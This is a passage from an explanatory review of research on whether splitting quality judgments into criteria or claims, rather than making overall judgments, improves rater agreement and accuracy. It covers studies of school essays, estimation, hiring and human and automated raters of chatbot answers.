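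Judges who couldn't decide looked for anything that might separate the scripts. One chose a story because it had paragraphs. Another, comparing vocabulary, noticed that one pupil had spelled "project" with a k and the other with a c, and thought this might be the only difference. Judges also sometimes mixed criteria when asked about each one separately. One who was supposed to be judging coherence chose a text because the other had left out the tips the task asked for.

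These recordings miss some of the reasoning, because the quickest judges often announced a choice without explaining it. But they show that two people can make the same choice for different reasons, which a record of the winner alone wouldn't show.

### The advantage of many markers

Schools and exam boards are interested in comparative judgement because examiners often disagree about essays. Holmes, Black and Morin (2017), in *Rank ordering versus marking*, tested it for Ofqual, England's exam regulator. Examiners judged 60 answers to each of three history questions by marking them with the usual mark scheme, ranking all 60 by quality, or comparing them in pairs. For ranking and comparing, a diagram of what a good answer should contain replaced the mark scheme.

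Once the researchers pooled the judgments from each method, paired comparisons had no advantage over marks or rankings. All three correlated at .56 to .58, on average, with students' marks on another part of the exam. The comparisons had appeared more reliable because their scale separation reliability was almost .9, while two examiners' marks typically correlated at only about .53. The examiners' individual rankings also came no closer to the principal examiner's than their marks did, with average correlations of .59 and .57.

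Benton and Gallacher tested more directly whether comparing improves judgment. Seventeen markers had each marked the 150 GCSE essays, and 16 other examiners had compared them in random pairs. Benton and Gallacher matched each examiner with a different marker. For every comparison the examiner had made, they looked up the marker's marks for the same two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. They then turned these artificial comparisons into a scale in the usual way.

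| Method | Judgments per essay | Estimated minutes per essay | Correlation with English Literature results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 1 | 7 | .54 |
| Average of two marks | 2 | 14 | .62 |
| Real comparisons, random pairs | 13.4 | 23.5 | .61 |
| Artificial comparisons from marks | 13.4 | 94 | .65 |
| Average of all 17 marks | 17 | 119 | .74 |

The artificial comparisons predicted the students' literature results at least as well as the real ones, although their markers had never seen two essays side by side. Benton and Gallacher conclude that comparative judgement works because it combines many judgments and its statistical model removes differences in strictness. Adjusting for how each marker used the scale raised the correlation for a single mark from .54 to .58, which closed about half the gap between one mark and the real comparisons.

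A single comparison is still faster than a single mark. Judges took about 3.5 minutes to compare two essays, while markers took an estimated 7 minutes to mark one. But two marks per essay predicted the literature results as well as 13 comparisons and took less time overall.

Holmes and colleagues simulated smaller studies and got an estimate more favorable to comparison. For one question, about five comparisons per answer predicted the other exam mark as well as two markers did, and took 12.5 minutes, compared with up to 30 for the marking. But they hadn't timed the marking and assumed it took about as long as ranking. The statistical model was also close to failing with so few comparisons, so an exam board would need more to be safe.

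### Overall pairwise choices in AI training

The high reliabilities in schools depend on comparing each text many times. Sickinger's judges compared each script about 28 times per session. In InstructGPT's training data, a single contractor ranking four answers compared each one with only the other three. A reliability of .91 for pooled comparisons is therefore weak evidence that one rater's choice between two chatbot answers is reliable.

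AI training makes up for this by having the reward model learn from choices about many different prompts, so one rater's random mistakes have less influence. Mistakes that most raters share don't cancel out, and scale separation reliability can't detect them. In Sickinger's study, scores from comparing whole scripts correlated with word count at .66 for short scripts and .70 for long ones. Longer scripts may have been better, or judges may have favored length, and reliability would be high either way. Comparing doesn't seem to make any length bias worse, since Benton and Gallacher found much the same relationship between length and scores whether examiners compared essays or marked them.

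Chatbot answers are also likely to be closer in quality than school essays. Sickinger chose scripts from the bottom of the scale to the top, whereas chatbot raters often compare answers that the same model gave to the same prompt. In the earlier calculation, the true variance was 3.6 and the error variance 0.4, which gave a reliability of .90. If the true variance fell to 0.4 and the error variance stayed the same, reliability would drop to .50. Raters would also have to decide more pairs on details as small as one spelling.

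If a company only needs to know which answer is better, these results favor paying for more overall comparisons before splitting them into criteria. In the time Sickinger's judges took to compare two scripts on four criteria, three people could have compared them as wholes. Extra overall comparisons look less worthwhile when an answer does well on one criterion and badly on another, like the false but charming explanation of why the sky is blue. A chatbot can write clearly and still be wrong, whereas language learners' grammar and vocabulary tend to improve together.

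## Accuracy: when split judgments come closer to a known answer

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong, so testing their accuracy requires an outside standard, such as a figure in an almanac or how long a patient lived. Most experiments of this kind come from psychology and management research. In the simplest ones, people estimate numbers.

### Estimating a number in parts

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 business students questions such as how many people dropped out of US high schools in 1969. Some students guessed directly. The others answered smaller questions, from which the researchers calculated an estimate. For dropouts, the smaller questions were:

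- What was the US population?
- What percentage of the population was in school, from kindergarten to graduate school?
- What percentage of those people were in high school?
- What percentage of high school students dropped out that year?

Suppose a student answers 200 million, 30%, 25% and 10%. Her estimate is

200 million × 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 1.5 million

The true figure was 2.69 million, so her estimate is off by a factor of 2.69 / 1.5 = 1.8. The researchers scored every estimate this way, dividing the larger number by the smaller, so that guesses five times too high and five times too low counted as equally wrong. In the first group of students, the median error was a factor of 5.3 for direct guesses and 2.2 for split estimates. With a true figure of 2.69 million, an error of 5.3 would mean an answer of about 500,000 or 14 million.

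The table gives the median error for direct and then split estimates in each of the three groups:

| Question | True answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families in the US | 57 million | not asked | 1.3, 1.3 | 1.4, 1.2 |
| High school dropouts | 2.69 million | 5.3, 2.2 | 5.4, 2.3 | 5.9, 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid color film used | 51 million | 21.1, 2.1 | 10.2, 7.0 | 5.1, 2.7 |
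| Pounds of tobacco produced | 1.8 billion | 103.2, 2.1 | 18.0, 7.4 | 9.0, 5.7 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 66.5 million | not asked | 831.3, 147.8 | 351.0, 184.7 |

Split estimates were significantly more accurate in nine of the 13 comparisons and less accurate in only one, by a tiny margin. They helped most on the questions students knew least about, largely by preventing wild guesses. On the tobacco question, 64% of direct guesses were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of split estimates. The size of the benefit is much less certain than its direction. Each version had only about 25 students per group, and the groups also differed in their instructions and in the wording and order of the questions.

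Two of the researchers and another professor had split the questions for the students. They did so without knowing the answers, and chose parts that people were likely to know something about. In a follow-up, 11 students who split two problems themselves did worse on both than 11 who received ready-made parts, though the differences could have been due to chance.

### When errors cancel and when they multiply

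Armstrong and colleagues expected errors in the estimates of the parts to offset one another. If one estimate is 20% too high and another 20% too low, their product is only 4% too low (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). But MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) point out in *Judgmental Decomposition* that if both are 20% too high, the product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44).

Even unrelated errors build up as the number of parts grows. Suppose a person estimates four parts and is typically off by a factor of two on each. The typical error in the product is then

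unrelated errors: 2^√4 = 4

errors all in the same direction: 2^4 = 16

If the same person's direct guess would be off by a factor of five, splitting helps in the first case and hurts in the second.

Most rating schemes add or average criterion ratings, which is safer than multiplying them. An error that affects every rating, such as one caused by a confident tone, doesn't cancel out in an average, but it doesn't grow either.

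### Extreme and uncertain quantities

MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that splitting helps only with numbers that are both very large and unfamiliar, because people have no feel for them. For example, the 1975 paper misprinted the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and later papers repeated the error.

They first reanalyzed 15 problems from the 1975 paper and from a 1988 study by MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic. Splitting improved accuracy on all nine problems with large, uncertain answers. For the six of these from the 1988 study, the typical error fell from a factor of 99.3 to a factor of 3.0. Splitting had no overall benefit on the remaining six of the 15 problems.

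They then ran a new experiment in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates of ten quantities, with these average errors:

| Quantity | True answer | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in the US per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Bushels of wheat produced in the world per year | 4.243 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
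| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |

Splitting improved accuracy for five of the six large quantities, and three of those gains were statistically significant. It reduced accuracy for three of the four small ones, although only the result for Argentine immigrants was significant on its own.

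That result arose because splitting made two of the four small quantities harder to estimate, by introducing the kind of huge number it was supposed to avoid. To arrive at a figure of 2,800, people had to start from the US population, which they typically misjudged by a factor of nearly two. The estimate of bank failures also started from the population. The experiment shows that a bad split can do harm, but it is weaker evidence that small quantities are unsuitable for splitting.

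On all six problems where the researchers asked, people who estimated the answer in parts also rated their knowledge of it lower than people who guessed directly did. The parts may still have been easier, since these ratings were about the final answer. When Henrion and colleagues asked about the parts themselves in 1993, people said these were easier to estimate than the whole.

Splitting also didn't produce more estimates within 10% of the true answer. Across all ten problems, 9.0% of split estimates were that close, compared with 10.9% of direct guesses. The benefit came from avoiding enormous errors. A rater who scores an answer from 1 to 7 can't be wrong by a factor of 93, so the largest gains in these experiments can't carry over to ratings of AI outputs.

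### Observing the parts and combining them

In these experiments, splitting changed what people thought about, and it also meant that a formula combined the parts instead of a person. Splitting may therefore have improved *observation* (how accurately people judged each part), *combination* (how well the parts were put together), or both.

Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* that a formula can use subjective ratings. One of their examples is the Apgar score for newborns. Someone rates each of the baby's heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and color from 0 to 2, and the formula adds up the five ratings.

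Einhorn's 1972 study comes close to isolating the effect of how ratings are combined. Pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was untreatable at the time. They rated each biopsy on nine features they considered relevant to severity, then rated its overall severity. Dawes reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, and that some correlations were in the wrong direction. A formula that combined the feature ratings did predict survival. Dawes, Faust and Meehl, in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (1993), call its predictions modest but significant.

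The pathologists noticed useful information in the biopsies that their overall ratings didn't reflect. The formula used the same pathologists' ratings of the same slides, so better observation can't explain why it did better. Rating the features first also wasn't enough to make the overall ratings accurate. Similarly, Cornelius and Lyness found that workers gave worse overall ratings of their jobs after rating the separate tasks.

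The comparison favored the formula in one respect, because its weights came from actual survival times, while the pathologists were rating severity and weren't trying to predict survival. Still, severity ought to have some connection with survival in a fatal disease.

Dawes argues that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one of his examples, an admissions officer must choose between two applicants to graduate school, one with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. To weigh 70 test points against 0.4 grade points, the officer would need to know how much each measure varies among applicants and how well it predicts success, but few officers know this.

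People are also inconsistent. In a study Dawes describes, 80 graduate students predicted other students' first-year grades from ten pieces of information. Their predictions correlated with the actual grades at .33 on average. Researchers then built a formula for each judge that imitated that judge's own predictions, and these formulas averaged .50. They knew nothing about which information mattered except what the judges' own predictions revealed, but they applied the same weights every time. (Giving all ten pieces of information equal weight did better still, at .60.)

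A formula can combine separate ratings, but it can't take over the combining that a rater does within each one. Dawes and colleagues concede that it isn't always clear where observing a feature ends and combining begins. In HelpSteer2, for example, the judgment is split into five scores, but correctness includes completeness, so a rater still has to weigh a false statement against a missing one before she can give that score.

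### How much a formula adds

Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues estimated the benefit of combining by formula in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013). They pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. With one partial exception, the people making overall judgments had at least as much information as the formula. The table shows how closely each method's predictions correlated with what happened later:

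| Outcome | Formula | Overall judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Career advancement | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | .31 | .16 |
| Grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 |

For job performance, the formulas accounted for 19% of the differences between people (.44 squared) and overall judgments for 8%. That is a large relative gain, but both methods left more than 80% of the differences unexplained.

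Some of the advantage may come from fitting the formulas to the same people whose results they predicted, which makes a formula look better than it would on new applicants. With the strictest correction for this, the advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes.

Before that correction, the formula did better in 24 of the 25 samples. In the exception, faculty ratings of 38 students correlated with later academic achievement at .74, compared with .54 for the formula. But the faculty also had a measure of earlier achievement that the formula left out. Dawes and colleagues note that, similarly, doctors who examined patients have outperformed formulas that used only the patients' records. Raters of AI outputs may have the same advantage when an answer has a serious fault that none of the criteria covers.

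Dawes and colleagues found that people who adjusted the formula's result did worse than the formula alone in the few settings where researchers had tested this. In one experiment, people tried to pick which of two baseball players had won an award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the player whose team had finished higher won 70% of the time. Anyone who always followed this rule would have got 14 answers right, but participants averaged fewer. Baseball experts did worse than the others, apparently because they followed the rule less often.

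### Whether splitting improves observation

There is less evidence that splitting helps people judge the parts more accurately. In *Distributional Ratings, Judgment Decomposition, and Their Impact on Interrater Agreement* (1990), Jako and Murphy compared ratings of videotaped lectures at three levels of splitting. They found that more splitting increased both agreement between raters and accuracy.

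The quality of a lecture can't be looked up, so researchers have to construct a standard to measure accuracy against. For example, in *Individual Differences Correlates of Accuracy in Evaluating Others' Performance Effectiveness*, Borman prepared 16 scripts for people playing managers and recruiting interviewers, each written to show chosen levels of skill. He filmed the performances, had experts rate them, and used those ratings as "true scores". These scores were still opinions, but the scripts gave an independent indication of what the experts should have seen.

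How Jako and Murphy measured accuracy is in dispute. Their abstract lists accuracy separately from agreement, but *Rating Accuracy and Cognitive Load Associated with the Distributional Assessment Model* (Vanhove, 2011) includes their study among those that treated agreement between raters as accuracy. If Vanhove is right, the experiment shows only that splitting judgments made raters agree more with each other.

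Other research suggests at least that observation matters. *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating* cites studies suggesting that the form raters fill in can affect what they notice and remember. In an experiment in *Relationship between observational accuracy and accuracy in evaluating performance*, 44 students watched four lecturers, estimated how often each behaved in particular ways, and evaluated their teaching. Students who estimated the behavior more accurately also tended to evaluate the teaching more accurately on three of four measures, including how well they told better lecturers from worse ones. But attentive students would probably do both tasks well, so the result doesn't show that asking about specific behavior improves an evaluation.

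In Heneman's dissertation experiment, 87 supervisors from a utility company rated broad traits more accurately than specific behavior, the opposite of what supporters of narrow questions would expect. His explanation is that people organize what they know about others by traits, so a question about a trait fits what they remember. Memory should matter less when raters can reread a chatbot's answer.

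The estimates of quantities fit Sanchez and Levine's finding that splitting a job into tasks helps when the tasks are simpler than the job. About half of their workers also received training in drawing inferences, which helped when they had a small or moderate number of tasks to rate. A long list of criteria could therefore reduce the benefit of training raters.

### When the standard is another opinion

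Some criteria for AI outputs can be checked without relying on raters' opinions. Whether the sky gets its color from the sea, for example, is a question of fact. Researchers could even test whether an answer is clear to a ten-year-old by giving it to some children and then asking them to explain why the sky is blue. They can also put known faults into the answers, much as Borman wrote different levels of skill into his scripts. Wu and Aji did this with factual errors, and crowd workers were no better at judging the answers when asked about accuracy alone. This result is evidence against the idea that splitting judgments helps raters observe better, at least for raters who don't check facts.

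For overall quality, the standard is usually the judgment of experts or a larger group of raters, so a protocol that looks more accurate may only be closer to those people's habits. If the experts favor long answers, for example, split ratings that ignore length will look less accurate. If researchers build the standard by adding up experts' ratings on each criterion, the split protocol has an advantage because its scores are calculated the same way.

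An opinion can still be a useful standard when it is based on better evidence than the raters had. Many of the job outcomes in Kuncel and colleagues' analysis were supervisors' ratings, but the supervisors had seen the employees at work. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be the opinion of a user who had followed its advice and seen the result. A company that collected such opinions could also use them to set the weights in a formula, as Einhorn did with survival times.

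Judging an answer differs from predicting someone's career. Dawes says that simple formulas work well when a higher score on each feature points toward a better outcome, whatever the other scores are. Test results and grades fit this description reasonably well. Length doesn't, because an answer can be too short or too long. Clarity doesn't either if a clear but false answer misleads more people than a confusing one. A single detail can also justify rejecting an answer, such as one wrong dose in well-written medical advice, whereas an interviewer who rejects a strong applicant over one odd remark is probably making a mistake.

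## Experiments with people who rate AI outputs

Most of the evidence concerns essays, jobs and hiring. A few research teams have compared split and overall judgments of chatbot answers and machine-written summaries. Raters usually agreed more when they split the judgment, but the researchers often changed something else too, such as the instructions, the rating scale or the raters.

### Free choice, written criteria and a checklist

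*LMUnit* (Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest difference. In its experiment, 15 experienced annotators compared pairs of answers to 20 prompts. One group picked the better answer with no guidance. A second group assessed each answer against a written five-point quality specification before choosing. For the third group, four experienced annotators wrote four to eight yes-or-no questions per prompt to check whether an answer was accurate and supported by the documents the chatbot had retrieved. The raters in this group answered those questions before choosing.

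| Group | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Unanimous choices (of 20) | Close splits (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 71% | 0.04 | 3 | 12 |
| Written criteria | 80% | 0.32 | 7 | 7 |
| Checklist | 86% | 0.52 | 11 | 5 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. It may seem odd that agreement of 71% gives a kappa of almost zero. The figures fit five raters per group, with agreement counted as the share of raters who sided with the majority. That share can't fall below 60% when five people choose between two answers. If all five tossed coins, they would split 5–0 in 2 cases out of 32, 4–1 in 10, and 3–2 in 20, so the average would be

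(2 × 100% + 10 × 80% + 20 × 60%) / 32 = 69%

On the same reading of the table, any two members of the free-choice group agreed on 54% of the questions, hardly more than if they had tossed coins. Agreement was 67% in the group with written criteria and 77% in the checklist group.

Experienced annotators could agree at close to chance levels because they care about different things, or because the two answers are about equally good. In the second case, low agreement isn't a problem, but a checklist would still raise agreement by giving everyone the same reason to prefer one answer.

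More than half of the gain in kappa (0.28 of 0.48) came with the written criteria alone, without questions about the particular prompt. The remaining 0.20 comes from four more unanimous choices out of 20, which could easily be chance. The difference between free choice and the checklist is less likely to be chance, though the groups were so small that one or two unusual raters could have affected it.

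Even the full gain doesn't show that single questions are easier to judge, because the checklist also told raters what to look for. A rater choosing freely might prefer the friendlier answer, but a list of questions about accuracy would tell them to ignore friendliness. A fourth group that read the questions but gave only an overall choice could have separated these effects. If that group had also reached a kappa of about 0.5, the benefit would come from sharing the questions, not from answering them one by one.

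In *LMUnit*, raters in the checklist group chose the answer that passed more of the questions 89% of the time. Saad-Falcon and colleagues conclude that the questions guided the choices. But the raters' overall preferences could also have influenced how they answered the questions, a halo effect like the one in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. Nobody compared the choices with an independent standard, so the study measures only agreement.

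Checklists may also help people who have to fix a model rather than rank its answers. In a second study, Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave their checklist-based automated rater to 16 researchers and engineers, who used it for a day or two alongside the kind they normally used, which gives a verdict and an explanation. Participants listed an average of 7.4 kinds of error with the checklist and 3.2 with the ordinary rater. They knew which tool was which, and the study counted the errors they named without testing whether each one was real.

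### Rating criteria before choosing

Quan tried a similar order of work with criteria that stayed the same for every prompt. Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, took 200 pairs of answers to creative writing prompts, mostly in Chinese, and randomly divided them into two sets. Three annotators chose the better answer in each pair of the first set. For the second set, annotators first scored the answers on five criteria:

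- how well the text matched what the user wanted
- expressiveness
- readability
- richness of content
- logic

Annotators judged individual criteria and then made an overall choice. Agreement was higher on the individual criteria than on direct overall choices. The final choices were also about five percentage points more consistent, and the extra questions slowed annotators by only about 10%.

With 100 pairs in each set, a difference of five points could easily be due to chance. If annotators agree about 70% of the time, two random sets of this size will often differ by four points or more even when the method is the same. *LMUnit* also reports a small gain, but the two results together are only slightly more convincing than either alone.

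Both results differ from Cornelius and Lyness's finding that rating the parts first made workers' overall ratings of their jobs worse. This may be because those workers had to give far more ratings. The higher agreement in the two newer experiments is also less likely to come from averaging, because the raters made the final choice themselves. They may still have done some averaging in their heads, and the 89% in *LMUnit* suggests that many of them roughly counted the passes.

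Scoring five criteria also added far less time in Quan's study than in Sickinger's study of school essays, where judges compared the texts separately on each criterion and took about three times as long. Quan's annotators scored all five criteria together, and Quan attributes the small delay to their spending most of their time understanding the prompt and the answers. Asking for every score while the text is fresh adds little time, but it also makes it easiest for one impression to influence all the scores.

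### The same experts, two methods

In *InFoBench*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) had the same three experts in language technology use both methods to judge five chatbots' answers to 50 instructions. The experts first gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. They then answered yes-or-no questions about the same answers, and the researchers calculated the share answered yes.

One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each beginning with "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. It comes with eight questions, including whether there are exactly ten reviews and whether each is one sentence long. If a chatbot's only mistake is to write one review in two sentences, it scores 7 out of 8 when the questions are applied strictly. On the overall scale, one expert might call this a slight error and give a 4, while another might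 give a 3 because the user asked for something specific and didn't get it. The experts agree on what is wrong but not on how much it matters, and the formula removes that disagreement by giving the error a fixed weight.

To compare the methods, Qin and colleagues took each pair of chatbots and recorded whether an expert's scores put the first ahead, the second ahead, or neither. The table shows Fleiss' kappa for these outcomes:

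| Instructions | Overall score | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (25) | 0.241 | 0.537 |
| Hard (25) | 0.302 | 0.493 |
| All (50) | 0.284 | 0.532 |

The gain was larger for the easy instructions than for the hard ones, though with 25 of each, the difference may be chance. In the full collection, easy instructions have fewer than three requirements each and hard ones have about six. Cognitive load theory would predict a larger gain for the hard instructions, so the result doesn't support the idea that splitting helps mainly by relieving an overloaded memory. Splitting may instead help by giving raters a shared definition of success, which would be useful for short instructions as well as long ones.

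The order of work also favored the questions. The experts always gave overall scores first, because the researchers didn't want the questions to influence those scores. The experts had therefore already read and scored every answer once when they reached the questions, and some of the improvement could come from that second look. Swapping the order for half the answers would have shown how much, although overall scores given after the questions would no longer be independent of them.

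The two methods also covered different qualities. The overall scale mentions inaccuracies, so an answer that follows the instruction but is false should lose points. The yes-or-no questions cover what the instruction asked for, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they left out truthfulness and harmlessness. Leaving out a quality that is hard to judge can easily raise agreement.

Huynh and colleagues used the same data to compare the two kinds of score with Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two sets of scores put pairs of items in the same order. It is 1 if the order always matches and 0 if there is no relation. For the human ratings in InfoBench, tau was 0.534. Ignoring ties, that would mean the two methods ordered about 23% of pairs in opposite ways, even though the same experts had scored the same answers. The split scores therefore aren't simply a less noisy version of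 the overall ones. Some of the mismatch is random error in both, and some probably reflects qualities that only one method counted.

For school essays, tau between overall and split human scores was 0.591, 0.656 and 0.681 on three writing tasks. These figures can't be compared directly with the InfoBench figure, because the overall and split essay scores came from different projects. Huynh and colleagues also combined the criteria by ranking one essay above another only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

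The essay study by Huynh and colleagues is one of the few studies of AI raters to use element interactivity. They describe a rubric as more complex if it has more criteria, if the descriptions of its score levels depend more on one another, and if raters have to resolve more ambiguity. They consider the overall rubric for the first writing task the most complex of the three. Human overall and split scores also matched least on that task, as we would expect if raters couldn't apply all the criteria at once. But the task had five separate criteria and the others had four, which makes the strict rule harder to satisfy and could lower tau even if raters weren't overloaded.

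The paper's main test of the theory used automated raters. On the first writing task, GPT-4o's agreement with human overall scores was 0.437. When it scored all five criteria in one request, its agreement with the human criterion scores ranged from 0.388 to 0.464 and was above 0.437 on four of the five. On the two simpler tasks, its overall scores agreed with people's better than most of its criterion scores did. This fits the theory, since splitting helped where the overall rubric was most complex. The second automated rater, Llama 3.1, didn't follow the pattern: on the first task, its agreement with people was 0.576 for overall scores, higher than for any of the five criteria. Neither result is much evidence about human memory, since a language model has different limits from a person.

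### Claim by claim

Other experiments split the text instead of the criteria. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, studied long summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, for which raters had to judge faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports what is in the summary. In one method, raters scored a whole summary. In the other, they marked each clause as supported or not, and the researchers calculated the percentage supported. Three people judged each of 120 summaries by each method. The table shows how far their scores for the same summary typically differed, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale:

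| Source of the summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with copying limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Because both methods concern faithfulness alone, the difference can't come from adding or dropping criteria. But averaging many yes-or-no answers reduces the spread between raters whatever the quality of the answers. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses, and raters who haven't read the source mark each one as supported with a probability of 80%. The standard deviation of their scores would be

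√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) = 0.089

or 8.9 points out of 100. The clause-by-clause figures in the table are about that size, so the narrow spread alone doesn't show that anyone read carefully. For the stories, the two methods also used different people, because the whole-summary ratings came from an earlier project.

A test with planted errors gives better evidence that the raters were accurate, because the correct answers were known. The researchers changed 50 clauses in human-written summaries of stories, for example by swapping a name or adding a negation, and left 50 others alone. Raters classified 93% of the 100 clauses correctly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. However, nobody looked for the same errors while rating whole summaries, so the test doesn't show that working clause by clause made raters more accurate. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the ones a language model makes.

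Whole-summary and clause-level ratings ranked the summarizing systems in the same order. If a company only wants to know which system is more faithful, whole-summary ratings may be enough, though it would need more of them to be equally sure. Clause-level ratings also show where the errors are.

Krishna and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to judging coherence, or whether a summary includes the most important points. Neither can be judged from a single clause. A summary can contradict the overall impression the source gives, or omit its central event, even if every sentence is true. The percentage also gives every clause the same weight, regardless of importance.

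### An interface that shows claims side by side

Krishna and colleagues used a formula to combine the parts, but *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) leaves that to the rater. Its interface uses GPT-4 to break two chatbot answers into short claims and lists them side by side. Claims that a program rates as less relevant to the user's question appear in lighter gray, and lines connect similar claims in the two answers. The rater can still read the original texts and chooses the more helpful answer as usual.

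The researchers recruited 160 people online, each of whom judged five pairs with the new interface and five with an ordinary one. Their choices matched the standard in 66.3% of cases with the claims and 61.6% without them, a statistically significant gain of 4.7 points (p = 0.029). The gain was 6.4 points when the researchers left out cases in which people said they were completely certain. Judgments with the claims took 18 seconds longer on average.

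The researchers defined "accuracy" as agreement with human preferences from a dataset for which Anthropic's crowd workers had chosen the more helpful of two answers. With the ordinary interface, participants matched these labels about as often as raters in earlier work had agreed with one another on helpfulness and harmlessness. The result shows that the tested interface brought participants' choices closer to those of the crowd workers. If the crowd workers had missed a factual error, a participant who noticed it would be counted as wrong.

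The earlier raters whose judgments set the standard had judged whole answers, so the standard gave the split interface no automatic advantage. The researchers also kept only pairs in which both answers had at least five sentences and differed in length by no more than 30 words, which limits the usual bias toward longer answers. But filtering left just ten pairs for the experiment, none of which required specialist knowledge. With 160 participants, we can be fairly confident that the interface helped on these ten pairs, but much less confident that it would help on others.

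The larger gain among people who were less certain fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that splitting helps most with unfamiliar quantities. Shi and colleagues cite that work as the basis for their design. But participants reported their certainty after using each interface, and several said the claims made them feel more confident. If the claims did raise confidence, removing the cases where participants were certain left different kinds of cases for each interface, and comparing them could exaggerate or hide the true effect.

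Before the experiment, Shi and colleagues tested the idea on simulated raters. A language model scored the answers, either whole or claim by claim. They then turned the scores into choices with the formula that reward models use, multiplying the difference between the scores by a number, β, that is low for an erratic rater. Splitting helped most when raters were erratic, but part of this benefit may come from how the scores were combined. The paper describes the score for a split answer as an average, but its equation adds up the scores of the claims. If two whole answers score 0.7 and 0.6 and β = 1, the simulated rater picks the better one 52% of the time. If each answer has ten claims with the same average scores, the totals are 7 and 6, and the rater picks the better one 73% of the time, even though the judgments are no better. The experiment with people doesn't have this problem.

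It's also unclear which part of the interface helped. In a smaller test, 36 people each judged nine pairs, three with each version of the interface. They matched the standard 66.7% of the time with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and 63% without the shading. Each figure covers 108 judgments, so there was one fewer match without the links and about four fewer without the shading, which could be chance. No version showed plain claims with neither links nor shading, which would have been the most direct test of splitting.

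Pointing raters to the relevant passage may not help them. When Krishna and colleagues highlighted the source sentences most relevant to each clause, raters were no more accurate (92%) than without highlights (93%). Most raters said they had to read the entire source anyway. Highlighting may work better in a chatbot comparison, where the two answers are short and the rater only has to compare them with each other.

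Shi and colleagues say their interface isn't suited to judging coherence, tone or style, because these are properties of the whole text. One participant warned that people might analyze the claims without ever reading the full answers. Others found the extra information distracting in simple comparisons. These limits apply to the two answers about the blue sky. Splitting answer B into claims makes it obvious that "it shows us the colour of the sea" is false, but a list of claims doesn't show how either answer would sound to a ten-year-old.

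### When the criteria are wrong

Careful people wrote the questions in *LMUnit* and *InfoBench*. Splitting judgments could make the feedback worse if the questions miss what matters, because raters would then agree on the wrong thing. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of criteria matters, using language models as the raters.

They collected 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets, picking pairs that are easy to get wrong. In many of them, the answer people had rejected was much longer, better formatted or more confident than the one they preferred. Two people then wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists. Each automated rater judged the pairs with no criteria, with criteria generated by a model, and with the human-written ones. The table shows how often its choice matched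 the human preference:

| Automated rater | No criteria | Model-written criteria | Human-written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

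Model-written criteria added 1.6 to 6.5 points for six of the seven raters. Replacing them with human-written criteria added another 22 to 28 points for every rater. The raters followed the same procedure in both cases, so the additional gain comes from better criteria, not from splitting itself.

Bad criteria can reverse a verdict. In one prompt, a user asks for Java code that converts database queries from the SQL language to the format used by the MongoDB system in "all the cases". The human-written criteria require the answer to say that covering every case isn't realistic and to state which cases it covers. The model-written criteria instead require particular programming tools that the user never mentioned and code that handles literally every case. An answer that states its limits therefore fails them, while one that falsely claims to handle everything passes. In another example, the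 user asks what the savings on 120,000 will be after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written criteria reward asking for the rate, while the model-written ones reward a correct calculation from an invented rate.

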